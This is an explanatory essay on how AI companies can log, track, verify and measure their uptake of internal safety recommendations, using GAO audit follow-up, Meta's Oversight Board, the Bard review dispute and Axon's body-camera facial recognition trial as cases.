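GAO's form had no space for what management planned before it received the advice. A company needs this information to judge later whether the advice changed the decision. The person who keeps the register should copy management's latest dated plan into the entry before the author sends the advice, or note that no written plan exists. People who reconstruct a plan afterward may confuse it with what the company ended up doing.

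### What happened to the Bard review

In March 2023, a recommendation against launching Google's chatbot Bard may never have reached the people who made the decision. Google was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. Two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles, recommended blocking Bard's release. According to Communications Today, two people familiar with the process said that the group's director, Jen Gennai, removed that recommendation from the document and played down the risks. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

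Gennai disputed this account. She said reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms". She had then sent the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, according to her statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a report based on *Bloomberg*'s interviews and documents. These leaders approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates. Gennai also argued that demos did not typically go through the same review steps, but an anonymous Google source flatly rejected this in Mammoth Times' *Former Google employee*.

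The two sides disagree about whether Gennai made the risks look smaller or larger, but in the statements these reports quote, she does not deny removing the recommendation. She may have added risks to the list and also removed the advice to block the launch.

Insurance Journal says Gennai "overruled" the evaluation, while Communications Today says she changed it. If she overruled the reviewers, a register should contain one rejected recommendation, but if she deleted their advice before anyone logged it, the register would contain no recommendation and the launch would not lower Google's uptake rate.

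A director can have legitimate reasons to limit what reviewers comment on, and OpenAI set limits for the outside reviewers of its gpt-oss model. The register should still include any advice that goes beyond such limits, along with who ruled it out of scope and why.

### How a log can mislead

The most direct way to detect softened advice is to compare drafts with final versions. *The Washington Post* did this with 12 draft audits from the inspector general's office at the US Agency for International Development and found that more than 400 negative references were missing from the final versions, according to POGO's *New Report of IG Concealment*. One draft criticized a $44 million program to limit waste and fraud in US aid to Pakistan, $32 million of which was spent on "fringe benefits, consultants and travel". The office moved that finding to a confidential letter to management. Its acting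 head said there was too little evidence to prove the program ineffective, and that a letter took less time than rewriting the finding. A State Department spokeswoman said another draft, on Egypt, had contained "inaccuracies" that were cleared up in a meeting, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *USAID Tamped down Internal Criticism over Egypt Work*.

Some of the 400 changes may have been proper. Under the auditing standards in GAO's *Report Content*, auditors should avoid adjectives and adverbs that imply criticism or unsupported conclusions. Counting deleted phrases therefore can't distinguish editing from suppression. Someone with both versions can check whether the action, the addressee or the severity changed, and ask why. The register should keep a time-stamped copy of every draft from when the author first shares it, and the author should sign the final version or attach an objection.

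Spoken advice leaves no draft to compare, and spoken claims that a model needs no review are also hard to check. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had falsely told her that the legal department had exempted a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board (TechYes, 2026). Murati said that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. If OpenAI had required a signed register entry for every exemption, she could have checked the register instead.

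A company can look for missing advice by comparing its register with its list of launches. If a launch has no entries, the reviewers might have had no objections, they might have raised objections only in a meeting, or nobody might have consulted them. Two employees told *Bloomberg* in 2023 that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions such as cloud services, so a launch there could plausibly have had no entries because nobody consulted the reviewers. The register should state for every launch whether a review took place and, if not, who decided against one.

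The simplest way to log spoken advice is for someone to write it down within a day. Under the FDA's rule, an employee who records a colleague's views must give that colleague the document, which provides a chance to correct it. It would be risky for a company to copy the part of the rule that gives staff memos outside the official file "no status or effect". That part encourages people to file their views, but it could also let executives dismiss a warning because it arrived by chat. Company lawyers may prefer to leave some advice unwritten, since a register can become evidence in court, but the company would then lose its best evidence that it took the advice seriously.

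Advisers can also raise the uptake rate by recommending easy things. If executives carry out four of a committee's ten recommendations, the rate is 40 percent. If the committee adds 15 items that the product team was going to do anyway, the rate rises to 76 percent, even though the same six recommendations are still undone. GAO's guide advises audit organizations to reward staff for getting action on their recommendations. A company that did the same would give its safety reviewers a reason to add such items.

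The fields for severity and management's earlier plan should make it possible to see whether the log is padded with minor or already planned recommendations. A reader can calculate the adoption rate for high-severity items alone and count the entries that asked for something already in the plan. The severity ratings are useful only if each recommendation's author sets them, because a manager could downgrade whatever the company had refused. Authors may also exaggerate, so the company needs written criteria for each rating. An addressee who disagrees can enter a second rating beside the first.

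Log entries are easiest to match to a decision when they are written after it. If someone at Google had opened a log after Bard's launch and entered the further training, guardrails and disclaimers as the reviewers' recommendations, it would have shown Google accepting all three and no objection to the launch. A time stamp that users cannot change would expose this, as would a batch of entries created on the same afternoon. Some late entries will be honest, though. According to an anonymous source in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, Google's reviewers had no deadline unless someone specified that a product was being prepared for launch, so a careful review could have arrived too late. A company should keep late entries, mark them as late and leave them out of the main rate.

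None of these remedies can recover advice that staff chose not to give. Current and former Google workers told *Bloomberg* that the company had instructed safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of its generative AI products, and ethics employees said speaking up had become futile. At a company like that, a complete register could show a high uptake rate because reviewers had stopped asking for anything difficult. Fewer high-severity entries per launch might be a sign of this, but could also mean the models had become safer. To find out which, someone outside the launch team would have to ask the reviewers in private what they had decided not to write down.

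## Recording the company's response and checking the work was done

After a reviewer sends a recommendation, the addressee has to answer it, somebody has to do the work, and somebody else has to check the result. The register has separate columns for the response and the work because one of these steps can happen without the others, as OMB's handling of GAO's two recommendations showed.

An AI company can manage with eight statuses, four for each column. The work column stays blank until someone reports that the action is complete or no longer needed.

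| Column | Status | When it applies | Who may set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Awaiting response | The addressee has not answered | The keeper of the register |
| Response | Accepted | The addressee agrees to the whole action and gives a date and a responsible person | The addressee |
| Response | Accepted in part | The addressee agrees to some of the action, and a named person signs for the remaining risk | The addressee |
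| Response | Rejected with signed risk acceptance | The addressee declines, and a named person signs for the risk | The person who signs |
| Work | Implemented as reported | The people responsible for the action report that they have finished | The addressee |
| Work | Implemented and verified | Someone who was not responsible for the action has checked it | The checker |
| Work | Overtaken by events | The action no longer has a purpose | The author or the author's successor |
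| Work | Reopened | A check fails, the company reverses the change, or the grounds for closing the entry no longer hold | The checker or the author |

Whoever changes a recommendation's status should add a line to the register with their name and the date, and leave the earlier lines in place. If an executive rejects a recommendation in March and carries it out in June after a bad test result, the register should show both decisions. The people who did the work can report that it is finished, but only someone else can mark it as verified.

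Partial acceptance needs a signature because it can otherwise become an easy way to refuse. In the coding model example, the reviewer asked the head of product to keep fine-tuning switched off for all customers. The head of product might agree to keep it off for the public but offer it to fifty vetted companies. The register's keeper should write down which part the head of product accepted, and someone should sign to accept the risk of giving those fifty companies access.

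A product manager could also abuse "overtaken by events" by arguing that the advice became moot when the company launched the coding model with fine-tuning on, even though the recommendation was still awaiting a response. The reviewer wrote the advice to prevent that launch, so the entry should stay open and overdue. The status would fit if the company had cancelled the model. When OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, any pending advice about safeguards for launch day lost its immediate purpose, though the next model could have the same problem. When GAO's staff give up on a recommendation, they judge whether its objective is important enough to pursue later in another audit. An author who marks an entry as overtaken should make the same judgment and, if the problem might return, open a new entry for the next model.

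### Signing for a refusal

Internal auditors work for the organizations they audit, much as safety staff work for the companies they advise. When managers decide to accept a risk, guidance in the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) suggests recording a description of the risk, the reason for concern, management's reason for not acting, the name of the person who accepted the risk and the date of the discussion.

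For the coding model, the register's keeper could copy the risk and the reason for concern from the reviewer's finding. The head of product signs the record on 9 March, declining to wait because several large customers have signed contracts that depend on the feature. A company should add an expiry date to this record, such as 30 June or the release of the next version of the model, whichever comes first. Without one, the decision could also cover a far more capable successor.

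Under the standards, if the auditor thinks the accepted risk is too high, the head of internal audit first tries to agree on a plan with the manager responsible, then goes to senior management and finally to the board. The board decides what to do, and auditors are not responsible for resolving the risk themselves. When auditors and management disagree about a recommendation, each side must be able to explain its position, and the final report can include a formal statement from each. A safety register can record both positions by letting the reviewer reply to the company's refusal in the same entry.

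Under the standards, an organization judges an accepted risk against its own tolerance for risk. This works well enough for a company that might lose its own money. But an AI company's risks can fall on others who have no say in that tolerance, such as a hospital locked out of its computers by malware that the coding model helped write. A signature therefore shows who made the decision, but not that the risk was reasonable. The signer should at least be senior enough to stop the launch, and the most serious risks may need the board's approval.

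Some managers refuse a recommendation by agreeing to it and then not carrying it out, and a log of responses alone would record this as acceptance. GAO's *Audit Resolution* (1987) examined how the Defense Department responded to its internal auditors. It found 45 recommendations that managers had agreed to carry out but that had been open for at least a year, in some cases as much as two years past the scheduled date. The department had reported potential benefits of $363 million from these recommendations, and GAO warned that it might permanently lose some of that money because of the delays.

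Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' current standards, auditors must obtain and document an explanation when managers make no progress by the agreed date. The head of internal audit then decides whether senior management has, "by delay or inaction", accepted a risk beyond the organization's tolerance. An AI company could give that decision to its head of safety. If the head of engineering had promised a new safeguard by 30 June and had not started it by July, the head of safety could agree to a new date or treat the delay as a refusal and ask for a signature. The entry should keep the original date either way. If nobody will sign, the matter should go to the next level of management, with the entry still marked as overdue.

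### Four grades of evidence

When the recipient of a recommendation reports that the work is finished, the checker must decide how much proof to ask for. GAO's 1991 guide observed that few auditors would accept, without verification, an agency's statement that it would take certain actions and that these would fix the problem. The guide advised auditors to at least compare the agency's plans and dates with the recommendation and examine the documents for carrying them out. It advised testing the action itself for more significant recommendations, and said critical ones that stayed undone might need another audit.

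A company can apply this advice by sorting evidence into four grades: management's statement, a document, a test of the change, and proof that the change still works later. The recommendation to retest each customer's fine-tuned version of the coding model shows how the grades differ.

On 25 June, the head of engineering writes that the retest is live. This statement could be wrong even if it is sincere. For example, the head of engineering may have heard it from a manager whose team had finished the code but not yet switched it on.

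The checker then asks for documents and receives the code change and a configuration file with the threshold set to the recommended 475 refusals out of 500. These are better evidence because they show what the engineers built and whether it matches the recommendation. However, a setting elsewhere could still exempt the company's largest customers.

For a test, the checker opens an ordinary customer account and fine-tunes the model on the same data that cut its refusals to 305 in February. The service should block the result. The checker should also submit a version that ought to pass, because a broken service that blocked everything would look just as safe in the first trial. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires records good enough for another competent person to repeat an auditor's work and reach the same result, so the checker should save the data, the model version and the scores.

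In October, the checker repeats the test on whichever model customers are now using and reviews the logs of every version they have fine-tuned since June. Each version should have a score, and none scoring below 475 should be in service. Auditors often have to work from samples, but the institute notes that data analysis software makes it easier to test everything. That suits an AI company, whose systems can log each fine-tuning job automatically. The check might reveal that the retest stopped running in August, when engineers moved the service to new servers.

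The right grade depends on what could go wrong. Someone outside the responsible team could verify a minor change by reading a document, while a high-severity recommendation should need a test. Any safeguard that has to keep working should also need a later check, but waiting for that check before closing an entry would leave finished work looking undone for months. *A brief guide to follow up*, from the accountancy body ACCA, advises internal auditors to agree in advance how to report actions that are complete but still need testing over time. The register could mark the retest as verified on 2 July, list the evidence as a test and give October as the date of the next check.

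Some recommendations are harder to test. To verify that fine-tuning is switched off for all customers, the checker has to try it from every type of account, including accounts with special contracts. To verify that the model's weights are safe from theft, the company may have to hire people to try to steal them, and a failed attempt would only show that those people couldn't do it in the time they had. The entry should describe what the checker tried, so that later readers know what "verified" covers.

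### Closing entries too early

The GAO study of the Defense Department also found how often officials had wrongly closed recommendations. Auditors looked at 377 recommendations that the Army, the Air Force and the department's inspector general had listed as implemented. They found that 84 percent had been implemented and had generally produced the expected benefits. The files for the other 16 percent, or about 60 recommendations, lacked documents to support closing them. In a separate group of 103 Navy recommendations, officials had closed 21 percent without taking the required action.

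The Navy's problem was more serious because its 21 percent were problems that remained unfixed, while a missing document may mean only that someone did the work and kept poor records. At the Navy's error rate, a company that closed 50 safety recommendations would have about ten unfixed problems listed as solved. An AI company's rate could be much lower or higher than the Navy's in the 1980s, and only independent checks would reveal it.

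Five years later, GAO's *Audit Resolution* (1992) examined whether managers at four federal agencies had properly closed and documented their inspectors general's recommendations. GAO asked OMB to revise Circular A-50, its instruction on audit follow-up, to let agencies close a recommendation on any of three grounds: they had taken the agreed action, they had taken another action that essentially met the auditors' intent, or changed circumstances had made the recommendation invalid. It also asked OMB to require agencies to prove the ground they used with documents. OMB declined both requests, so GAO closed the two recommendations as not implemented.

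An AI company can adopt the three grounds without waiting for a circular. The second needs the most care, because managers tend to think their own alternative is good enough. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, an alternative plan replaces the original if the auditors agree that it is at least satisfactory, and they then track it until it is complete. For a safety recommendation, whoever wrote it should decide whether the alternative is satisfactory. The third ground needs evidence too. If the head of product argues that a new training method has made the retest unnecessary, the entry should contain test results for models trained that way.

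Checkers can have conflicts of interest too. Safety researchers at AI companies often build safeguards as well as recommend them, and a researcher who wrote the retest shouldn't verify it. The institute lists the percentage of completed recommendations that achieve the desired outcome as a possible measure of an audit team's performance, but notes that the result also depends on management. If a company judged its safety team by that percentage, the team would have a reason to accept weak evidence. ACCA suggests deciding who in the audit team can clear an action and whether someone should review the quality of that decision. A small safety team could ask the company's internal auditors to recheck a few randomly chosen closed entries each quarter.

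### How the Oversight Board grades Meta

The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, has one of the most detailed public systems for tracking how a technology company responds to advice. Meta does not have to follow the Board's recommendations. *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains that the Board grades Meta's response separately from what Meta does afterward.

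It grades the response on three factors: whether Meta addressed every part of the recommendation, gave a concrete timeline and committed to action. A response with all three is "comprehensive", one with two is "somewhat comprehensive", and anything less is "not comprehensive". A committee of Board members then places Meta's progress in one of seven categories:

- published information demonstrates implementation
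- published information demonstrates partial implementation
- Meta has reported progress
- Meta reports that it has implemented the recommendation or already does the work, but has published nothing to demonstrate it
- Meta declined after assessing feasibility
- Meta omitted, declined or reframed the recommendation
- Meta has not yet given its first response

When Meta says it has finished implementing a recommendation but offers no proof, the Board puts the claim in a separate category rather than counting the recommendation as demonstrated or treating the claim as false. Readers can then see that the evidence is missing. An AI company's register would do the same with the label "implemented as reported".

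One case about posts on breast cancer shows why the two grades need to be separate. The Oversight Board had asked Meta always to tell users which specific rule they had broken. It graded Meta's response as not comprehensive, but found published evidence that Meta had partly implemented the recommendation. The Board had also asked Meta to tell users when automation was used to take action against their posts. It graded that response as somewhat comprehensive, but Meta published nothing to show that it had done what it reported. Ranking the two recommendations by Meta's responses alone would put the second ahead, although the public evidence of implementation is stronger for the first.

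The category for reframed recommendations would also be useful inside an AI company. The person answering a recommendation may promise something easier than what the reviewer requested, such as monitoring fine-tuned models when the request was for a block. A hurried reader might log that as an acceptance, so the register's keeper should compare the wording of the response with that of the recommended action and ask the reviewer whether the promise would meet the recommendation's purpose.

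Meta uses different labels for its own responses. Its *Oversight Board recommendations* page defines "Implementing in Full" as meaning that Meta agrees with a recommendation and "have or will implement it in full", so the label covers both finished work and promises. "Implementing in Part" requires Meta to agree only with the recommendation's overall aim. Other labels cover recommendations whose feasibility Meta is still assessing and work that Meta says it already does. Meta also publishes each recommendation's current status, which removes some of the ambiguity.

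The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 317 recommendations since 2021, of which 74 percent were implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already did. By December 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). In an appendix, Meta gave the status of 73 recommendations about its policies and enforcement that it was tracking in the second half of 2025. It listed 13 as complete, 47 as in progress, 12 as long term and one as having no further updates.

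The 74 percent figure is hard to use as a measure of how much advice Meta followed because it combines changes the Board confirmed with unfinished work and Meta's unproven claims, which the Board's own categories separate. The figure for demonstrated implementation alone would be lower and more informative. An AI company would have the same problem if it reported a combined figure for "implemented or in progress" to its board of directors.

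The Oversight Board's grading system needs some adjustment before an internal safety team can use it, because the Board is outside Meta. The Board consults internal Meta data as well as public information, but its top grade depends on what Meta publishes. An internal team could ask for an account on the system being tested and run the test itself, but it would usually have less freedom than the Board to tell the public that management had offered no proof.

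### Axon and the reopening of closed advice

A company can follow a recommendation for years and then stop. In 2019, the AI ethics board of Axon, the dominant US supplier of police body cameras, advised against putting facial recognition on them until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, ethnicities, genders and other groups. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* quotes the board's conclusion that the technology was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body-worn cameras".

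Axon agreed. Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras* reported that Barry Friedman, a member of the board, thought a fix for the accuracy problem "could be years" away. The board had also considered uses that might be less controversial, including matching faces against a small "most wanted" list, and found problems with each.

In December 2025, police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* described a trial with about 50 officers. One watch list contained 6,341 people whom the authorities had flagged for reasons such as being violent or likely to escape, and another added 724 people with serious criminal warrants. Officers received no alerts about matches, and trained staff reviewed the matches later at the station.

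Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, gave the company's explanation on 2 December in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that Axon had continued laboratory research after 2019, that the technology had become "significantly more accurate" and that the rules for overseeing it were clearer. He called the trial early-stage field research and wrote, "This is not a launch." He said Axon would tune the system to make misidentification extremely unlikely, even if that meant missing some people on the list, and that a human would review every possible match.

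This defence has some merit, but the board had advised against using facial recognition on body cameras until it met two conditions, and the quoted advice contains no exception for trials. The trial ran on real officers' cameras and searched for real people. In the defence's favour, laboratory tests can't fully show how a camera performs on a moving officer in an Edmonton winter, and withholding alerts reduced the chance that an officer would confront the wrong person. The technology could also have improved a great deal in six years.

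The evidence on the two conditions is also incomplete. Smith wrote in the post that accuracy had improved but gave no error rate. Axon came close to conceding that the second condition, equal performance, was still unmet when it told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle affect all facial recognition systems and "can disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals". Friedman, by then a former chair of the board, called for Axon to disclose its evaluations and wanted more evidence that the technology had improved since 2019.

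The people who had set the conditions were no longer in a position to judge them, because Friedman and seven other members had resigned in 2022 over Axon's plans for a Taser-equipped drone. Axon now has an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, and Smith wrote that the company was proceeding "with insights from" it. That phrase does not make clear whether the council recommended the trial, opposed it or suggested changes.

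Later reports have not settled the matter. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, from April 2026, reported that a fault had stopped the matching for a week. Alberta's privacy commissioner had warned that the police did not have approval for the trial, while the police argued that they only had to submit a privacy assessment. The chair of the city's police commission expected a report from the police before any further action. In October, Axon (2026) announced a new camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, but the announcement doesn't mention facial recognition.

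If Axon had kept a register, the 2019 recommendation would have been correctly marked as implemented and verified for about six years. Someone should have reopened the entry before the Edmonton trial began, because leaving it closed would have credited Axon with following advice it had set aside. Axon could have closed it again by showing an independent checker that the technology met both conditions, or an executive could have signed to accept the risk of going ahead without that proof.

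AI models change faster than body cameras, so an AI company will face this problem more often. A yearly review of closed entries could miss several releases, so it would be better to review each entry in response to the events that could undo it: a new version of the model, a change to the safeguard, the expiry of a signed risk acceptance or a claim that management has met a condition. If the original author has left, whoever inherited the entry can judge such a claim. For the coding model, any plan to switch on fine-tuning would prompt a review of the March recommendation, and the head of product would need a test result of at least 475 refusals before going ahead.

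## Calculating an uptake rate

Once checkers have verified the entries in a register, anyone with access to it can count them. The basic figure is the uptake rate:

uptake rate = recommendations implemented within time T ÷ all recommendations issued in the period

The uptake rate is the share of recommendations issued in a given period that the company implements within a fixed time of receiving each one. If a safety committee made 40 recommendations between January and March, and the company implemented 26 of them within 180 days of receiving each one, the 180-day uptake rate is 26 ÷ 40, or 65 percent. The denominator includes recommendations that management rejected or never answered, but excludes approvals and entries logged after the decision.

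### Why the window has to be fixed

Suppose a committee makes 20 recommendations in January and 20 in December. By the end of the year, the company has implemented 15 from January and two from December, so the uptake rate is 17 out of 40, or 42.5 percent. Without the December recommendations, which the company had much less time to implement, the rate would have been 75 percent.

The December recommendations may eventually be adopted as often as January's, but nobody can know until they have had as much time. With a 180-day window, the company would leave them out of the rate until the end of June and report them as open in the meantime.

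The company should time each recommendation separately, from when the author sends it to when the action takes effect, even if a checker confirms the action later. In the coding model example, the retest of customers' fine-tuned versions met its 30 June deadline because it went live on 25 June, although the checker didn't verify it until 2 July. The company should wait a few weeks after the window closes before it publishes a rate, or finished work that nobody has checked yet will look undone.

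The Mercatus Center, a policy research group, notes that no law sets a time limit for completing action on a GAO recommendation, so GAO chooses the length of its own window. Its most recent change to that length shows how much the choice can affect the uptake rate.

### How GAO's rate rose from 70 to 77 percent

GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, published in January 2026, gives a government-wide rate of 77 percent, the share of recommendations from fiscal year 2020 that agencies had implemented by the end of fiscal year 2025. GAO staff must verify what agencies report, and GAO gives no credit for partly finished work.

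A year earlier the rate was 70 percent, down from 75 percent and well short of GAO's goal of 80 (Government Executive, 2024). The rise since then doesn't show that agencies improved, because GAO changed the window from four years to five. The 70 percent rate and the later one describe the same recommendations from fiscal year 2020, first after four years and then after five.

GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2024* includes a chart of that cohort's progress. With the latest figure added, it looks like this:

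| Time since fiscal year 2020 | Share implemented |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 3 years | 54% |
| 4 years | 70% |
| 5 years | 77% |

GAO made the change because its recommendations increasingly concern complex problems that involve several agencies, which take longer to fix, and because agencies keep working after the fourth year. Past cohorts had gained an average of four percentage points in the fifth year, and the 2020 cohort gained seven, which a four-year window would have missed. Of the 2020 recommendations that agencies had implemented by year five, they finished about 30 percent after year three. This fits poorly with the observation in GAO's 1991 guide that agencies usually acted within three years or not at all.

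GAO announced the change a year ahead and explains it in a footnote, but its summary table lists the rates for 2020 to 2025 in a single row: 77, 76, 77, 75, 70 and 77 percent. Anyone who skips the footnote will see a dip and a rebound. It would be fairer to compare the 2020 and 2019 cohorts after the same number of years. The 2019 cohort had reached 75 percent after four years, and an average fifth-year gain would have raised that to about 79, which would put the 2020 cohort slightly behind.

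The target has also become easier to reach. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* keeps it at 80 percent for 2026 and 2027, although agencies now have an extra year to implement recommendations. When a company lengthens its window, it should recalculate its earlier rates and reconsider its target.

GAO's window also varies in length. Agencies had almost six years to act on a recommendation from October 2019 but only five for one from September 2020, because GAO checks both on the same day. That difference hardly matters over five years, but it would make a rate based on a 30-day window unreliable.

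### Partial credit and lists with no window

GAO also publishes rates with no time window. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) covers its work on reducing duplication among programs and saving money in other ways, and tracks 2,148 items going back to 2011. Most are recommendations to agencies, and 145 are matters for Congress to consider. As of March 2026, Congress and the agencies had fully addressed 1,538 items and partly addressed 124.

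GAO's headline figure combines the fully and partially addressed items, for a total of 1,662, or 77 percent. Its match with the government-wide rate is a coincidence. Counting only the fully addressed items gives 72 percent, and giving half credit for the partially addressed ones gives 74 percent. FedScoop, citing a GAO official, reported that about 77 percent of the recommendations "have been implemented", which counts 124 partially addressed items as implemented.

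The denominator leaves out another 165 items that GAO closed because changing circumstances had made them invalid. Including them would make the rate for fully addressed items 66 percent. Leaving them out is reasonable if events really did make the advice pointless. An AI company could also leave out entries correctly marked as overtaken by events, as long as it published how many it had removed.

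Because the rate has no time window, the 2,148 items also include 97 new ones that agencies have had little time to address. As of March 2024, according to GAO, Congress and agencies had fully addressed 1,341 of 2,018 items, or 66 percent. The rate has since risen to 72 percent, partly because the list grew by only 130 items while the number fully addressed grew by 197. If GAO stopped making recommendations, the rate would keep rising as agencies worked through the old ones.

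GAO (2026) reports that agencies have implemented about 84 percent of more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations made since 2010. Agencies have had 15 years to act on some of these, so we can't conclude from this figure that they take cybersecurity advice more seriously than other advice.

### Four rates from one register

In this invented example, an AI company's register contains 60 recommendations from the first half of a year. The keeper of the register recorded each one's status 180 days after its author sent it. By then, checkers had verified 36 as implemented. The company had partly implemented six, rejected eight and left ten open. Authors had rated 12 of the 60 as critical, the top severity rating, and checkers had verified four of those as implemented.

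| What the company counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Critical recommendations only | 4 ÷ 12 | 33% |
| All recommendations | 36 ÷ 60 | 60% |
| All except rejected ones | 36 ÷ 52 | 69% |
| All except rejected ones, with partial work counted as full | 42 ÷ 52 | 81% |

An executive could accurately tell the board that the company had acted on 81 percent of the recommendations it didn't reject. If the executive also left out the ten open recommendations because work on them was still in progress, the figure would be 42 out of 42, or 100 percent.

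An uptake rate that leaves out rejected recommendations is a poor main measure because the company can raise it by rejecting more advice. If executives rejected all ten open recommendations on the last day, this rate would jump from 69 to 86 percent, while the rate for all recommendations would stay at 60 percent. The rate without rejections is still worth knowing because it leaves out refusals that may have been justified and comes closer to measuring whether managers do what they agreed to do.

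Partly implemented recommendations are harder to score fairly. Limiting fine-tuning of the coding model to fifty vetted companies could remove most of the danger or very little, depending on which companies they are, but half credit would give both cases the same score. It is simpler to count partial work as not implemented and publish the number of partial cases beside the rate, so that readers can adjust it themselves.

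### Severity

The company in the example implemented 32 of its 48 less serious recommendations, or 67 percent, but only a third of the critical ones. This difference isn't visible in the overall rate of 60 percent, because the less serious recommendations outnumber the critical ones four to one.

One remedy is to give serious recommendations more weight:

weighted rate = total weight of implemented recommendations ÷ total weight of all recommendations

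If a critical recommendation counts five times as much as any other, the company scores (4 × 5 + 32) ÷ (12 × 5 + 48), or 48 percent. With a weight of two, it scores 56 percent, and with a weight of ten, 43 percent. Nobody can show that advice against a dangerous launch is worth exactly five requests for better documentation, so whoever sets the weight has considerable control over the score. Reporting separate rates for critical recommendations and for all recommendations gives a board more information and requires no weights.

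The author has to assign the severity rating when issuing the recommendation, because labels added later can bias the rate. For example, GAO's *Priority Recommendations* defines priority recommendations as those that agencies have not implemented and that deserve attention from top officials. Recommendations that an agency implements quickly don't make the list, so agencies will tend to have a lower implementation rate for priority recommendations than for the rest. FEDweek reported that the Defense Department had implemented 26 percent of its high-priority recommendations from 2014 to 2017, compared with 41 percent of all its recommendations from those years. Some of that gap may come from the way GAO chose the list.

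### What twelve recommendations can show

The company implemented four of 12 critical recommendations, or 33 percent. That count is exact, but it is weak evidence of how the company usually treats critical advice, because one different decision would have changed the rate to 25 or 42 percent.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If someone could repeat the same process many times and calculate a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true underlying rate. For small counts, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

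(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of recommendations and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For the critical recommendations, p = 4/12 and n = 12, so the interval runs from about 14 to 61 percent. The company might normally follow as few as one in seven of them or as many as three in five. For all 60 recommendations, the interval is 47 to 71 percent.

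The textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small samples. If the company had implemented none of the 12 recommendations, the formula would give an interval from zero to zero, wrongly implying that the true rate is certain to be zero. The Wilson interval would run from zero to 24 percent. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the textbook interval is erratic and recommended Wilson's, or a Bayesian alternative, for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about tests of AI models. In its simulations, with as few as three data points, only the Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

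The interval is useful even when the register lists every recommendation in the company, because chance affects the events being counted. Washington State's guidance on public health statistics makes the same argument about death rates, where officials count every death. In a safety register, chance can affect, for example, which models failed their tests that year and which executive was on leave. A board can ignore the interval if it only wants to know what happened, but needs it to judge whether the company has a habit of ignoring critical advice.

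The Wilson interval probably understates the uncertainty. It treats the 12 recommendations as independent, but five of them might be about the same launch and depend on one executive's decision. The company should also report how many separate decisions the recommendations concern.

Small numbers make comparisons between AI companies especially unreliable. Suppose a second company implemented eight of its 12 critical recommendations, twice as many as the first. Its interval, 39 to 86 percent, overlaps with the first company's. If chance alone had determined which 12 of their combined 24 recommendations the companies implemented, a gap at least this large would still appear about 22 percent of the time. A ranking of the two could easily reflect luck, even if both companies defined "recommendation" and "critical" in the same way, which they probably would not.

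*Use of confidence intervals*, UK government guidance on screening statistics, advises that when small numbers produce wide limits, the measurement is not useful. This is a reason to pool several periods of a safety register before drawing conclusions about critical advice. If the company kept implementing a third of its critical recommendations for four periods, it would have implemented 16 out of 48, and the interval would narrow to between 22 and 47 percent. The board could then be fairly confident that the company was rejecting or neglecting more than half of its critical recommendations. In the meantime, the board can read all 12 entries in an afternoon, which would probably teach it more than the rate.

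### How long implementation takes

Two companies can have the same rate after 180 days even if one usually acts within a week and the other in the fifth month. The median time to implementation would distinguish them, but there are two ways to calculate it.

Suppose the median time to implementation for the 36 implemented recommendations in the invented register is 24 days. This median makes uptake look too fast because it leaves out the 24 recommendations that the company had not fully implemented. A more accurate measure is the time the company took to implement half of the whole cohort, or 30 of the 60 recommendations. Suppose it implemented the 30th on day 61. The company never implemented half of the critical recommendations, so the correct entry for their median is "not reached". By the same method, the median for GAO's 2020 cohort falls in the third year, when the share implemented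 passed 50 percent.

A survival curve can also include recent recommendations. Medical researchers use these curves to estimate how long patients live when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For a register of recommendations, the curve shows the share that the company has not yet implemented at each point after they were made.

Suppose a company has 20 recommendations that are 90 days old and 20 that are 30 days old. Within the first 30 days, it implemented six from the older group and four from the newer one, leaving 30 of the 40, or 75 percent, undone at day 30. Only the older group has data after that point. Of the 14 in that group that were undone at day 30, the company implemented seven, or half, by day 90. The estimated share still undone at day 90 is 75 percent × 50 percent, or 37.5 percent, so the estimated 90-day uptake rate is 62.5 percent. Dividing the 17 implemented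 recommendations by 40 would give 42.5 percent, because it would treat the newer group as if it had already had 90 days.

This method assumes that the newer recommendations will fare like the older ones. That assumption could fail if a new chief executive has just arrived or the latest advice is more demanding. Rejected recommendations should stay in the calculation for the whole period, counted as not implemented. If the company removed them from the calculation on the day it rejected them, as researchers do with patients who move away, the method would assume that the company was going to implement them at the same pace as the rest.

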